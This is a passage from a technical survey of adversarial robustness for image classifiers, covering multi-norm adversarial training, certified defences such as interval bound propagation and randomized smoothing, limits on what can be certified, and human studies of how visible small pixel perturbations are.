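MAX and AVG run a separate attack for each norm. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combined the attacks in a method called multi steepest descent (MSD). At each iteration, MSD computes an L-infinity, an L2 and an L1 step from the current point, projects each result onto the ball for its norm and keeps the one with the highest loss, so a single attack can switch norms along the way.

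On MNIST, Maini and colleagues reported union accuracy of 58.4% for MSD, 42.1% for MAX and 34.9% for AVG. MSD was also easier to tune. About 40% of its training runs exceeded 50% accuracy, while only 10% of MAX runs exceeded 40%. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 0.03, union accuracy was 47.0% for MSD, 34.9% for MAX and 40.6% for AVG.

Later tests make the CIFAR-10 result look less impressive. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a network from Maini's team trained on all three norms, and it kept 35.5% under L-infinity, which is also the most its union accuracy could be. The slightly larger budget of 8/255 explains little of the difference from 47.0%. When Croce and Hein retrained all the methods on one architecture, MSD had no advantage over MAX:

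| Method | Clean | Union | Time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | 84.6% | 40.1% | 479 s |
| MAX | 80.4% | 44.0% | 466 s |
| MSD | 81.1% | 43.9% | 306 s |
| SAT, one random norm per batch | 83.9% | 40.4% | 161 s |
| E-AT, only L1 and L-infinity | 81.9% | 42.4% | 160 s |

In the paper's fine-tuning measurements, ordinary L-infinity training took 151 seconds. The paper's own method, E-AT, trains only on L1 and L-infinity. It leaves out L2 because a linear classifier that is robust within the L1 and L-infinity budgets is also robust within an L2 radius of about 0.61. For each batch, E-AT picks one of the two norms, more often the one in which the network currently makes more errors. With error rates of 90% under L1 and 50% under L-infinity, it would pick L1 64% of the time.

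Croce and Hein tested whether the linear argument holds for networks. They raised the L-infinity budget from 4/255 to 16/255 while lowering the L1 budget from 24 to 6, keeping the product constant so that the predicted L2 radius stayed near 0.61. The measured L2 robustness curves were similar for all the budget pairs. The radius guaranteed without the linear argument varies from 0.13 to 0.44 across these pairs, so the similar curves are good evidence that trained networks behave nearly linearly in this respect.

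E-AT can also fine-tune a network that is already trained. Three epochs raised the accuracy of a large CIFAR-10 network trained for L-infinity robustness from 8.1% to 58.3% under L1 and from 66.9% to 78.2% under L2, but lowered its L-infinity accuracy from 65.6% to 54.3%. Its union accuracy rose from 8.1% to 51.2%. Fine-tuning the same network on L1 alone gave 70.2% under L1 but only 33.9% under L-infinity. On ImageNet, one epoch of E-AT raised a transformer's union accuracy from 2.7% to 26.7%.

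Jiang and Singh (2024) try to reduce that loss in *RAMP*. For images the network classifies correctly under L-infinity attack, they penalize different predictions under L1 attack. They also mix in parts of the weight updates from ordinary training to preserve clean accuracy. Fine-tuning this way reached a union accuracy of 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet, and training a ResNet-18 from scratch reached 44.6%.

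Jiang and Singh say they chose the L1 and L-infinity pair because those balls have the largest volumes. But at the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, the L1 ball has a smaller volume than either the L2 or the L-infinity ball. The d-th root of the volume is about 0.063 for L-infinity, 0.037 for L2 and 0.021 for L1. In the accuracy tables, robustness carries over least between L1 and L-infinity, which is a better justification for the choice.

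Two papers from 2026 report modest gains in union accuracy. *S2O* adds a penalty based on the statistics of the weights to Jiang and Singh's method. *Robust CurveMoE* sends each image to a suitable mix of specialised subnetworks. Its union accuracy is 18.2% on CIFAR-100 and 39.7% on ImageNet-100, compared with 15.2% and 35.8% for MSD.

The choice of optimiser and stopping point can matter as much as these methods. When Yan and colleagues trained a wide residual network on L1 and L-infinity, union accuracy at the best checkpoint was 37.7% with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and 40.6% with an optimiser designed to find flat regions of the loss. Their ImageNet network had a union accuracy of 20.2% at its best checkpoint but 7.8% at the end of training.

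### Attacks outside the training norms

Training on several norms also helps somewhat against attacks that no norm describes. Croce and Hein tested networks on eight unfamiliar attacks, including patches, artificial fog and elastic distortion. The L-infinity network classified 2.0% of images correctly under all eight, the L1 network 8.6% and the E-AT network 15.9%. One of the eight was an L0 attack, under which the L-infinity network's accuracy was 7.3% and the L1 network's was 40.9%.

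Training against a new attack type later can also reduce robustness to the original one. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) starts from a network with 51.4% accuracy under L-infinity and 14.9% under StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values. Fine-tuning on the worse of the two attacks for 25 epochs raised StAdv accuracy to 57.8% but lowered L-infinity accuracy to 44.3%. Adding a regularisation term during the original training raised StAdv accuracy only to 34.8%, but did not lower L-infinity accuracy.

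### Thirty defences in four norms

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues compared 30 defences over the full range of budgets. For each image, they found the smallest perturbation that fooled a network. A network's score is the average size of these perturbations, as a percentage of the average for an imaginary network that matches the best defence in the pool on every image. If a network's average is 7.6 levels and the imaginary network's is 10, the score is 76. The table shows five of the CIFAR-10 networks:

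| Trained on | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity (ResNet-18) | 23.5 | 24.2 | 56.4 | 70.7 |
| L2 (ResNet-18) | 50.1 | 64.1 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| L1 | 63.4 | 81.9 | 73.9 | 43.3 |
| L0 | 72.2 | 17.3 | 19.9 | 13.5 |
| L1, L2 and L-infinity | 64.6 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 45.6 |

The two ResNet-18s come from the same team, so they are the fairest comparison. Training on L2 instead of L-infinity lowers the score by 16 points under L-infinity and raises it by at least 26 under every other norm. L0 training carries over worst. Even its high L0 score may be inflated, because GRS lowered that network's accuracy much further.

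At the benchmark budgets, the L2-trained ResNet-18 beats the network that Maini's team trained on three norms in all three of them, with 44.1% against 35.5% under L-infinity, 77.1% against 58.9% under L2 and 43.1% against 41.3% under L1. Better training recipes probably explain this, since joint training clearly won when Croce and Hein compared methods on one architecture.

The full curves also show that most defences in this study change rank as ε changes. At an L2 budget of 0.5, one L-infinity-trained network leads the network from Maini's team by 71.1% to 58.9%. The order reverses at larger budgets, and Maini's network scores slightly higher over the whole curve, at 60.4 against 59.5. Under L-infinity, the researchers found only one pair whose order reversed above the benchmark budget, so most L-infinity reordering must happen at smaller budgets, where accuracy on clean images matters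 more.

### Benchmark scores in 2026

The best results among these 30 defences, each measured with AutoAttack on 1,000 images, were:

| Dataset | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67.8% | 77.1% | 52.0% |
| ImageNet | 53.9% | 34.3% | 40.9% |

These results are not records in every norm. In 2021, Croce and Hein had already measured 81.7% under L2 for a larger CIFAR-10 network, as well as the 70.2% under L1 that they reached by fine-tuning.

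*VanillaBench* (July 2026) reports robust accuracy at 8/255 of 27% to 64% on CIFAR-10 and 16% to 54% on CIFAR-100 for the RobustBench models it covers. None of the CIFAR-10 models reaches the clean accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture. Where the architectures match directly, the robust model's clean accuracy is 4.8 to 7.8 points lower.

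## Which guarantees can be proved for each norm?

A certificate proves that no perturbation within the budget changes a network's answer on a given image. Testing against known attacks can't prove this, because a better attack may still succeed. L-infinity certificates mostly come from tracking an interval for each coordinate through the network, and the best methods certify 36% to 40% of CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255. L2 certificates mostly come from adding random noise to the image, which works on large networks but gives weak L-infinity guarantees in high dimension. L0 verifiers can handle about five changed pixels on small networks.

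### Passing a cube through a network

An L-infinity budget gives each coordinate its own interval, from x − ε to x + ε. Interval bound propagation (IBP) uses these to compute an interval for every unit in the first layer, then for every unit in the next, and so on up to the class scores. For a linear layer with weights W and constants b, the output intervals have

centre Wx + b and half-width |W|ε

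where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights, and ε stands for a vector with ε in every entry. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives this rule but calls the half-width the edge length. For a unit with weights w, the half-width is ε‖w‖₁, the same dual norm that gives the gain of the sign step. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so IBP simply applies it to both ends of the interval.

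Suppose an image has two coordinates, (0.5, 0.4), and the budget is 0.1. Two hidden units compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the correct class beats the other by

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5

| | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Half-width | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Interval | 0.7 to 1.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| After the ReLU | 0.7 to 1.1 | 0 to 0.3 |

The lowest margin these intervals allow is 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.1, so IBP cannot certify the image. With a budget of 0.05, the lowest margin is 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, so IBP can certify it.

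The network is also robust at 0.1, but IBP fails to prove it because it treats the two units as independent. The first unit reaches 0.7 only when x₁ is 0.4, and the second reaches 0.3 only when x₁ is 0.6, so these values cannot occur together. Branch and bound, a slower method, splits the problem into cases according to whether a ReLU is on or off. If the second unit is on, the margin simplifies to 2x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.1. If it is off, the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.2. Both are positive, so the image is certified. However, every unit whose interval includes zero can double the number of cases, and exact verification is NP-complete.

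Intervals fit the balls of other norms less well. The smallest cube around an L2 ball of radius 0.5 has ε = 0.5, which is enough to turn every image grey. A verifier can use the ball itself in the first layer, where the half-width of each output interval becomes ε‖w‖₂, but the layer's output set is no longer a ball.

### Certified L-infinity accuracy on CIFAR-10

Verifiers can rarely certify the robustness of networks produced by ordinary adversarial training. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained one network on PGD examples at 2/255 and another at 8/255. Their accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.3% and 41.6%, respectively, but branch and bound, with up to 600 seconds per image, certified only 1.2% and 0.0% of the first 500 test images. The networks may well be robust on many of the other images, but branch and bound could not prove it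 within the time limit.

Certified training therefore includes the verifier's bound in the loss. An attack gives a lower bound on the worst loss in the cube and IBP gives an upper bound, and most recent methods minimise a weighted mixture of the two. Surprisingly, IBP works better for training than tighter bounds do, apparently because its loss is smoother and easier to minimise. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replaced the attack part of the mixture. Their method, AD-CERT, trains the network to give the same class probabilities on attacked images as an adversarially trained teacher gives on clean ones. They compared it with earlier methods on CIFAR-10:

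| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP alone | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP, a mixture of losses | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| CC-Dist, De Palma's method | 81.6% | 64.6% | 55.1% | 35.5% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet | 67.7% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 40.4% |

At 2/255, the newer methods certify about nine points more than IBP alone. At 8/255, all the ReLU networks are within 0.6 points of each other, which is about the size of the random variation. De Palma measured 35.05% for CC-Dist over six runs, with a 95% confidence interval of half a point either way.

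SortNet leads at 8/255 because its architecture prevents any class score from changing by more than the largest change to any input coordinate. If the correct score exceeds every other score by more than 2ε, no perturbation within the budget ε can change the prediction. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation at 8/255.

True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. For AD-CERT at 8/255, these are 35.8% and 36.7%, so the true value is known to within 0.9 percentage points. But AD-CERT is much less accurate under attack than the best CIFAR-10 defence that Scionis and colleagues tested, which kept 67.8% under AutoAttack at the same budget but comes without a proof. On MNIST, the loss of accuracy is negligible. At a budget of 0.3, Melis and colleagues certify 94.0% of images, slightly more than their uncertified teacher kept under attack.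 On ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, De Palma certified only 14.1% at 1/255.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into one with an L2 guarantee. It adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate, classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common answer. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that the guarantee can be proved without knowledge of the classifier's internals, so the method works on networks too large for branch and bound.

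Cohen and colleagues proved the standard guarantee in 2019. If the top class wins a share p of the noisy copies, no perturbation shorter than

r = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64, more than the usual L2 budget of 0.5.

The formula comes from the worst possible base classifier, which has a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. Along that direction the noise is a single normal variable, so the formula does not depend on the number of coordinates. If the classifier assigns a share p of the noisy copies to the top class, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) away. Moving the image that far puts it on the boundary, where the share falls to half. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, shows that the same move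 cannot reduce the share further for any other base classifier that starts with the same p.

The original theorem also uses the runner-up's share. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* that implementations usually set it to 1 − p, which gives the formula above. The top class's share, p, has to be estimated from samples, so the certificate is statistical. Yang, Duan and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies and allowed a 0.1% chance of error. Even if all the copies agree, this proves only that p is at least 99.993%, so the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

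### The cost of covering a cube

To certify an L-infinity budget this way, the L2 ball has to reach the corners of the cube, so its radius must be at least the corner displacement, ε√d. The last two columns of the table give the largest share of noisy copies that may go to other classes:

| Image and budget | L2 radius needed | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.43 | 19% | 33% |
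| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.025% | 4% |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224, 4/255 | 6.09 | practically none | 6 in ten billion |

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, the classifier must assign the top class to about 96% of the noisy copies. This is hard because the noise has a standard deviation as large as the whole range from black to white. On ImageNet at 4/255 with the same σ, the permitted error rate is so small that proving it would take about 12 billion copies of each image. With 100,000 copies, even a unanimous vote certifies an L-infinity budget of only 2.5/255. Keeping the required share at 96% for the 4/255 budget would require raising σ to 3.5.

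Dividing the L2 radius by √d also gives the largest L-infinity radius that Gaussian smoothing can certify from p alone. This is because the base classifier could have a flat boundary perpendicular to a diagonal of the cube, and such a classifier attains the limit exactly.

### Would another kind of noise help?

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would give similar guarantees for other norms, and this proved true for L1. Yang and colleagues used noise drawn uniformly between −λ and λ, which certifies an L1 radius of 2λ(p − ½). At an L1 radius of 4, their best networks certified 33% of CIFAR-10 images and 39% of ImageNet images, compared with 3% and 14% for earlier work with Laplace noise. The method cannot usefully certify the usual L1 budgets of 12 and 40, because the radius can never exceed λ and noise of ±12 would make any image unrecognizable. The formula is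 conservative here because it also covers attacks that change one coordinate by 12, which is impossible within the pixel range.

For L-infinity, two results from 2020 limit what any noise distribution can do. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, assume that the guarantee must hold for every base classifier. Let g be the lead over the runner-up, in share of noisy copies, above which the answer is guaranteed not to change. They prove that the average squared noise per coordinate must be at least

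(dε² / 800) × (1 − g) / g²

and that 99% of the coordinates need noise whose variance grows in proportion to d.

The proof requires that shifting the noise by any allowed perturbation hardly changes its distribution. Otherwise, some base classifier could give a different answer on the shifted noise. A shift to a corner of the cube has length ε√d, so the noise must spread at least on that scale in the corner's direction. At least d/2 of these directions can be chosen perpendicular to each other, and by Pythagoras's theorem their squared spreads add up. The total squared noise therefore grows with d², or with d per coordinate.

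Blum and colleagues conclude that Gaussian smoothing followed by division by √d is almost optimal. Their bound supports this for how the noise grows with d, but its constant is small. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and a lead of 92 points (96% against 4%), the bound requires a standard deviation of only about five levels, while the Gaussian method needs 255. At the same budget and lead, the bound reaches 255 levels only for images about 1,700 pixels wide. The theorem therefore does not rule out much better noise for small images.

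Yang and colleagues prove a limit on the radius itself, and theirs holds even if the noise distribution varies from image to image. They make two assumptions:

- If the top class wins by a certain fixed margin, its majority must survive every perturbation of size up to ε.
- For any two inputs at a distance of 1 or more, some base classifier must give clearly different shares after smoothing.

If the margin is small enough compared with that difference in shares, the certified L-infinity radius is at most a constant divided by √d, where d is the dimension. For L2 and L1, the upper limit is a constant, so those radii need not shrink as d grows.

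The second assumption, which they call very mild, is quite strong under L-infinity. Two images are at distance 1 if a single coordinate is black in one and white in the other, so the smoothing has to preserve every such difference, even though a classifier of photographs rarely needs to detect a change in one coordinate. With Gaussian noise of σ = 1, the shares for two such images can differ by at most 38 percentage points; with σ = 7, by at most 6.

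If each CIFAR-10 pixel becomes a 7 by 7 block of identical pixels, d becomes 49 times as large and the corner displacement at 8/255 grows from 1.74 to 12.2. But the base classifier can average each block, which reduces noise of σ = 7 to σ = 1, so the picture is as recognisable as before and the top class still has to win only 96% of the noisy copies. Real high-resolution photographs contain new detail as well as repetition, so averaging helps less. In practice, *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that certified L2 radii are similar on small and large images, so the L-infinity radii shrink as images get larger.

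*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes a related result of Wu and colleagues that, for any noise symmetric about zero, limits the L2 radius to 5/√d times a typical length of the noise. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, this limit stays near 5σ because the typical length grows as σ√d, although the paper describes the limit as falling with d.

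### Using more than one probability

These limits apply to certificates that use only class shares under a single kind of noise. Li and colleagues avoid them by also measuring the top class's share under a second distribution, such as the same noise restricted to short vectors. The second share rules out many of the worst cases. For example, if the base classifier makes almost no mistakes on short noise vectors, few of its errors can lie close to the image.

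They prove that this method can certify an L2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d when d is large enough, which corresponds to an L-infinity radius of 0.02σ regardless of how much larger d gets. With σ = 1, that is about five levels. The proof assumes that the base classifier makes no errors on noise vectors below a certain length, and that these make up a fixed share of the noise. Li and colleagues found signs that a well-trained ImageNet classifier meets this condition on many images. The guaranteed growth with √d depends on this assumption, but the certificates don't, since they are computed from the two measured shares.

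*Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (2024) extends the analysis to other noise distributions, but its √d bound needs a similar assumption. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adds different information, a limit on how fast the base classifier's output can change. An earlier method that measures many statistics of the base classifier also gives larger radii, but according to Yang and colleagues it is 100 times slower. Smoothing has still not become a standard L-infinity method, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes smoothing's L-infinity radii as inherently small.

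### Two certificates that cover every norm between them

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, showed that an L1 certificate and an L-infinity certificate together can cover every norm in between. For a linear classifier, as noted earlier, the two guarantees extend to the convex hull of the L1 ball and the L-infinity cube. When the L1 budget ε₁ is a whole multiple of the L-infinity budget ε∞, the largest Lp ball inside the hull has radius

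ε₁^(1/p) × ε∞^(1 − 1/p)

For p = 2, this is the geometric mean of the two budgets. The radius does not depend on d, whereas the radius that fits inside the two balls without the hull shrinks as d grows. With the CIFAR-10 budgets Croce and Hein used, 2 for L1 and 2/255 for L-infinity, the radii are:

| p | Inside the two balls | Inside the hull |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.138 | 0.315 |
| 2 | 0.037 | 0.125 |
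| 4 | 0.008 | 0.031 |

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the hull argument holds only within the linear piece that contains the image. Croce and Hein therefore add a term to the training loss that pushes both the edges of that piece and the decision boundary away from each training image, in L1 and L-infinity distance.

They then used existing verifiers to check each network against L1, L2 and L-infinity perturbations. On CIFAR-10, with an L2 budget of 0.1, their network had a certified accuracy of 35.4% under all three, while the other training methods they tried reached at most 2%. On MNIST, with budgets of 1, 0.3 and 0.1 for L1, L2 and L-infinity, its certified accuracy was 79.2%. These were the first networks with useful guarantees in several norms at once, but the CIFAR-10 budgets are only a sixth to a quarter of the usual ones, and accuracy on clean images fell to 53%.

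### Proofs for a few changed pixels

An L0 budget is hard for verifiers to handle because the allowed set is not convex. A 28 by 28 image has about 2.4 trillion possible sets of five pixels to change. Enclosing all the allowed images in one box doesn't help, because any pixel could be among the five, so the box would contain every possible image.

*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) derives the convex hull of an L0 ball, which is the smallest convex set that contains the ball. For a grey image, each pixel's change is measured as a fraction of the distance to the end of its range in that direction. An image is in the hull if every pixel is within its range and these fractions add up to no more than the number of pixels the attacker may change. Without the range condition, the set would be a stretched L1 ball.

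The hull gives much tighter bounds than the stretched ball. Suppose four pixels can lower a linear margin by up to 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and the attacker may change two of them. The largest possible drop over the hull is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, exactly what the attacker can achieve. It is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 over the stretched ball and 1.2 over the box. If the margin starts at 0.9, only the hull's bound certifies the image. Yet the hull and the stretched ball have almost the same volume in high dimension, so volume is again a poor guide to what an attacker can do.

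These bounds made CoVerD, a leading exact L0 verifier, 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks, with a geometric mean speedup of 3.16.

A year later, *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) changed how the verifier divides the pixel sets. The method can start with a broad claim, for example that the answer is safe whenever at least two of the changed pixels come from a certain group. If the bounds cannot prove a claim, the method splits it, either by fixing one more changed pixel or by replacing the group with smaller, overlapping groups that together contain every possible combination. Three groups of three pixels can cover all six pairs from a set of four, so three checks replace six. When a claim cannot be split further, an exact solver decides it.

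FocusBranch verified 87.2% of the test cases with five changed pixels on fully connected networks, in 75 seconds on average, and 85.9% on convolutional networks, in 151 seconds. The strongest earlier verifier, which uses the bounds of Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, verified 42.5% and 61.4%, respectively. The networks were small, and only 10 of the images came from CIFAR-10, so verifiers are not yet close to certifying the 20-pixel budgets tested in attack papers.

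### When adversarial examples must exist

Some theorems run in the opposite direction and prove that no classifier can be robust. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* considers images as points in a cube with sides from 0 to 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and let U be the highest probability density of that class. Then for L2 and L-infinity alike, a random image from the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε with probability at least

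1 − U exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

If the images were random noise, U would be 1, and an L2 budget of 0.5 would be enough to attack at least 93% of them. Real classes are far more concentrated. If a class fills only half of the range in each coordinate, U = 2ᵈ. For CIFAR-10 images, the formula then gives no guarantee for ε below about 18.3, but above about 18.5 it guarantees adversarial examples for nearly every image.

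An L2 budget of 18.5 is possible, since opposite corners of the cube are 55 apart. An L-infinity budget cannot usefully exceed 1, so the theorem proves nothing about L-infinity for such a class. As d grows, the L2 budget can grow with √d to offset the rising density, but the L-infinity budget still cannot usefully grow past 1. Even for L2, the theorem does not show that networks must fail at the usual budget of 0.5, because 18.5 is 37 times larger.

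The guarantee under L-infinity is weak, but no proof of this kind could make it much stronger. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* notes that some examples nearly match it. One is a classifier that checks only whether the first coordinate is above 0.5. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change its answer only when that coordinate is within 8/255 of 0.5, which is true of about 6% of random images at any resolution.

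For L0, the corresponding guarantee is 1 − 2U exp(−k²/d), where k is the number of changed coordinates. With U = 1 and d = 3,072, it reaches 90% when k = 96, about 3% of the coordinates. This guarantee also becomes vacuous when the class is concentrated enough.

Concentration may therefore matter more than dimension. The paper proves that copying each MNIST pixel into a b by b block multiplies the unavoidable L2 vulnerability threshold by exactly b, so the larger image is no easier to attack relative to its size. In the paper's experiments, CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to attack than networks for MNIST enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, with or without adversarial training, although images in the two datasets have nearly the same number of coordinates. The paper attributes this at least partly to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images, which spreads each class over more of the cube and lowers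 U.

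## Does a small L-infinity change look small to people?

A small L-infinity change often looks small, but the norm doesn't guarantee it. People mostly miss changes of one or two brightness levels, and whether they notice a change of eight levels depends on the pattern. On CIFAR-10, a few changes within the usual budget alter what the picture shows. Conversely, people can miss a one-pixel shift of the whole image, although its L-infinity size is far above any budget in use.

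### Two separate claims

Calling a budget "imperceptible" can mean that people cannot see any change within it, or that it contains every change people cannot see. Neither claim follows from the definition of a norm. An attacker who wants to stay hidden relies on the first, while a defender who treats robustness within the budget as protection against all invisible changes relies on the second.

Suppose one perturbation brightens every coordinate of an image by eight levels, and another raises or lowers each coordinate by eight levels at random. The absolute changes are identical, so they have the same size in L-infinity, L2, L1 and L0. But the brightened image looks like a slightly longer exposure, while the other looks grainy. From a distance, the eye blurs neighbouring pixels together. Averaging over a block of 4 by 4 pixels typically shrinks the random change to two levels but leaves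 the brightening at eight.

Shifting a picture one pixel to the right can change a coordinate by the full range wherever a black pixel borders a white one. The shift then has an L-infinity size of 1, about 32 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) describes two slightly shifted or rotated 32 by 32 images that still look like the originals but that networks misclassify. Each has an L-infinity distance of at least 0.87 and an L2 distance of at least 15.8 from its original, and differs from it in at least 3,010 of the 3,072 coordinates. Training on L-infinity perturbations doesn't remove this weakness, as *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) points out.

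### When people first notice a change

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested whether any norm matches the point at which people notice a difference. They used 299-by-299-pixel photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and prepared ten kinds of change for each. Participants pressed a key to strengthen the change step by step, could return to the original at any time, and stopped when the picture first looked different. Of the 68 people recruited online, 42 passed all the attention checks.

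If people judged by some p-norm, all the just-noticeable versions of a photograph would have the same size in that norm. They did not:

| Photograph | Coordinates changed | Median change when noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 288 red values, scattered | 62 levels |
| Cat | 288 red values around the eyes | 37 levels |
| Panda | 288 red values, scattered | 57.5 levels |
| Panda | all three colours of 96 scattered pixels | 31 levels |
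| Cat | a rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels | 35 levels |
| Cat | a square of 101 by 101 pixels | 12 levels |
| Panda | a square of 101 by 101 pixels | 6 levels |
| Panda | the whole image, towards mid-grey | 9.5 levels |

The first four rows are evidence against every p-norm as a measure of visibility. Each of those changes affects 288 coordinates equally, so any p-norm predicts the same threshold for the two cat rows, and the same for the two panda rows. But people noticed smaller changes around the eyes, and when all three colours of a pixel changed together.

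The two areas on the cat are a problem specifically for L-infinity, because it ignores how many coordinates change. Tanay and Griffin had made the same objection in 2016 and called the choice of L-infinity "reasonable but arbitrary". The last two rows are odd for all norms, because changing the whole panda is at least as large as changing the square by the same amount, yet people noticed the square sooner. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's edge stood out against the black and white fur.

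Their data also include a shift towards mid-grey, which is similar to the brightening example. On the panda, participants noticed an FGSM pattern at a median L1 size of 1,068,581, or about four levels per coordinate. They did not notice the grey shift, which also changes every coordinate equally, until it reached 9.5 levels.

The 3-norm fitted the judgements least badly. That ranking depends partly on the team's choice to put the norms on a common scale by dividing each perturbation's size by the photograph's size. The ranking is therefore weak support for switching to p = 3, but the rejection of all the norms doesn't depend on it.

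### Visibility at the usual budgets

Kurakin and colleagues judged by eye that changes of up to 16 levels look like slight noise at most. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested whether 330 people could spot such changes. Each person saw ten bird photographs in five versions, the original and attacks at 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels. They did poorly on the smallest changes, but recognised attacked images as altered more than half the time at four levels and over 80% of the time at eight. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that an attack at 8/255 may be too easy to spot to count as a real success.

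A test in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) gave much lower figures. Participants viewed 25 attacked and 25 clean images in random order, and flagged 27.4% of the attacked ones with a budget of eight levels and 42% with a budget of 16. Differences in design probably explain some of the gap, because Redgrave and Czajka showed people an example of a strong attack beforehand and several versions of each bird.

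Attacks with the same L-infinity budget can also differ greatly in how visible they are. In a second test from the 2026 paper, ten people saw 40 images, all attacked with a budget of 16 levels, and had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two. These percentages are not detection rates, because each person had to pick half the images.

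Two smaller studies also suggest that the setting matters. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), eight people viewed single images and judged whether each was original or modified. They judged 91.5% of clean images to be original, but only 11.5% and 19.2% of images from two attacks that work directly on pixels. For an attack that uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, the figure was 57%. By contrast, six US election-security experts reviewed physical adversarial examples for *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) and chose 16/255 as an "imperceivable" L-infinity level. They chose 2 for L2 and 20 for L1.

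### Budgets that change what an image shows

A visible change may not matter if the picture still shows the same thing. Sharif and colleagues tested this weaker requirement by asking 399 people to name the object or digit in each image. One group saw originals, another saw ordinary adversarial examples, and a third saw images altered to mislead people as well as the network. For L2 and L-infinity, the researchers made the misleading images by steering the attack towards low structural similarity (SSIM), a score that compares brightness, contrast and local patterns. For L0, a team member edited the digits by hand.

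| Limit | Originals | Ordinary attack | Attack aimed at people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.1, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |
| L2, 6, CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L0, about 5% of pixels on average, MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |

The percentages are the share of correct answers. These limits are loose by current standards. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 is 25.5 levels, three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and an L2 budget of 6 is twelve times the usual one. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that fooling people may be impossible at lower limits. Their results show that the images an attack ordinarily produces poorly represent the full range of images in the ball, because ordinary attacks are not designed to change what people see.

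Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for changes within the budget that alter an image's true class but not the network's prediction, the reverse of the usual attack. For each of 100 MNIST digits, their program searched for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to guide the change. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

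At a budget of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of digits and the hand edits on 26%. At 0.4, the rates were 37% and 88%. For pure black and white pixels, treating every value above 0.5 as ink still recovers the original digit at any budget below 0.5, as argued earlier. But at a budget of 0.4, blank paper can darken to 0.4 and ink can fade to 0.6, so the old and new strokes look almost equally strong, and people read the digit that the strokes now suggest.

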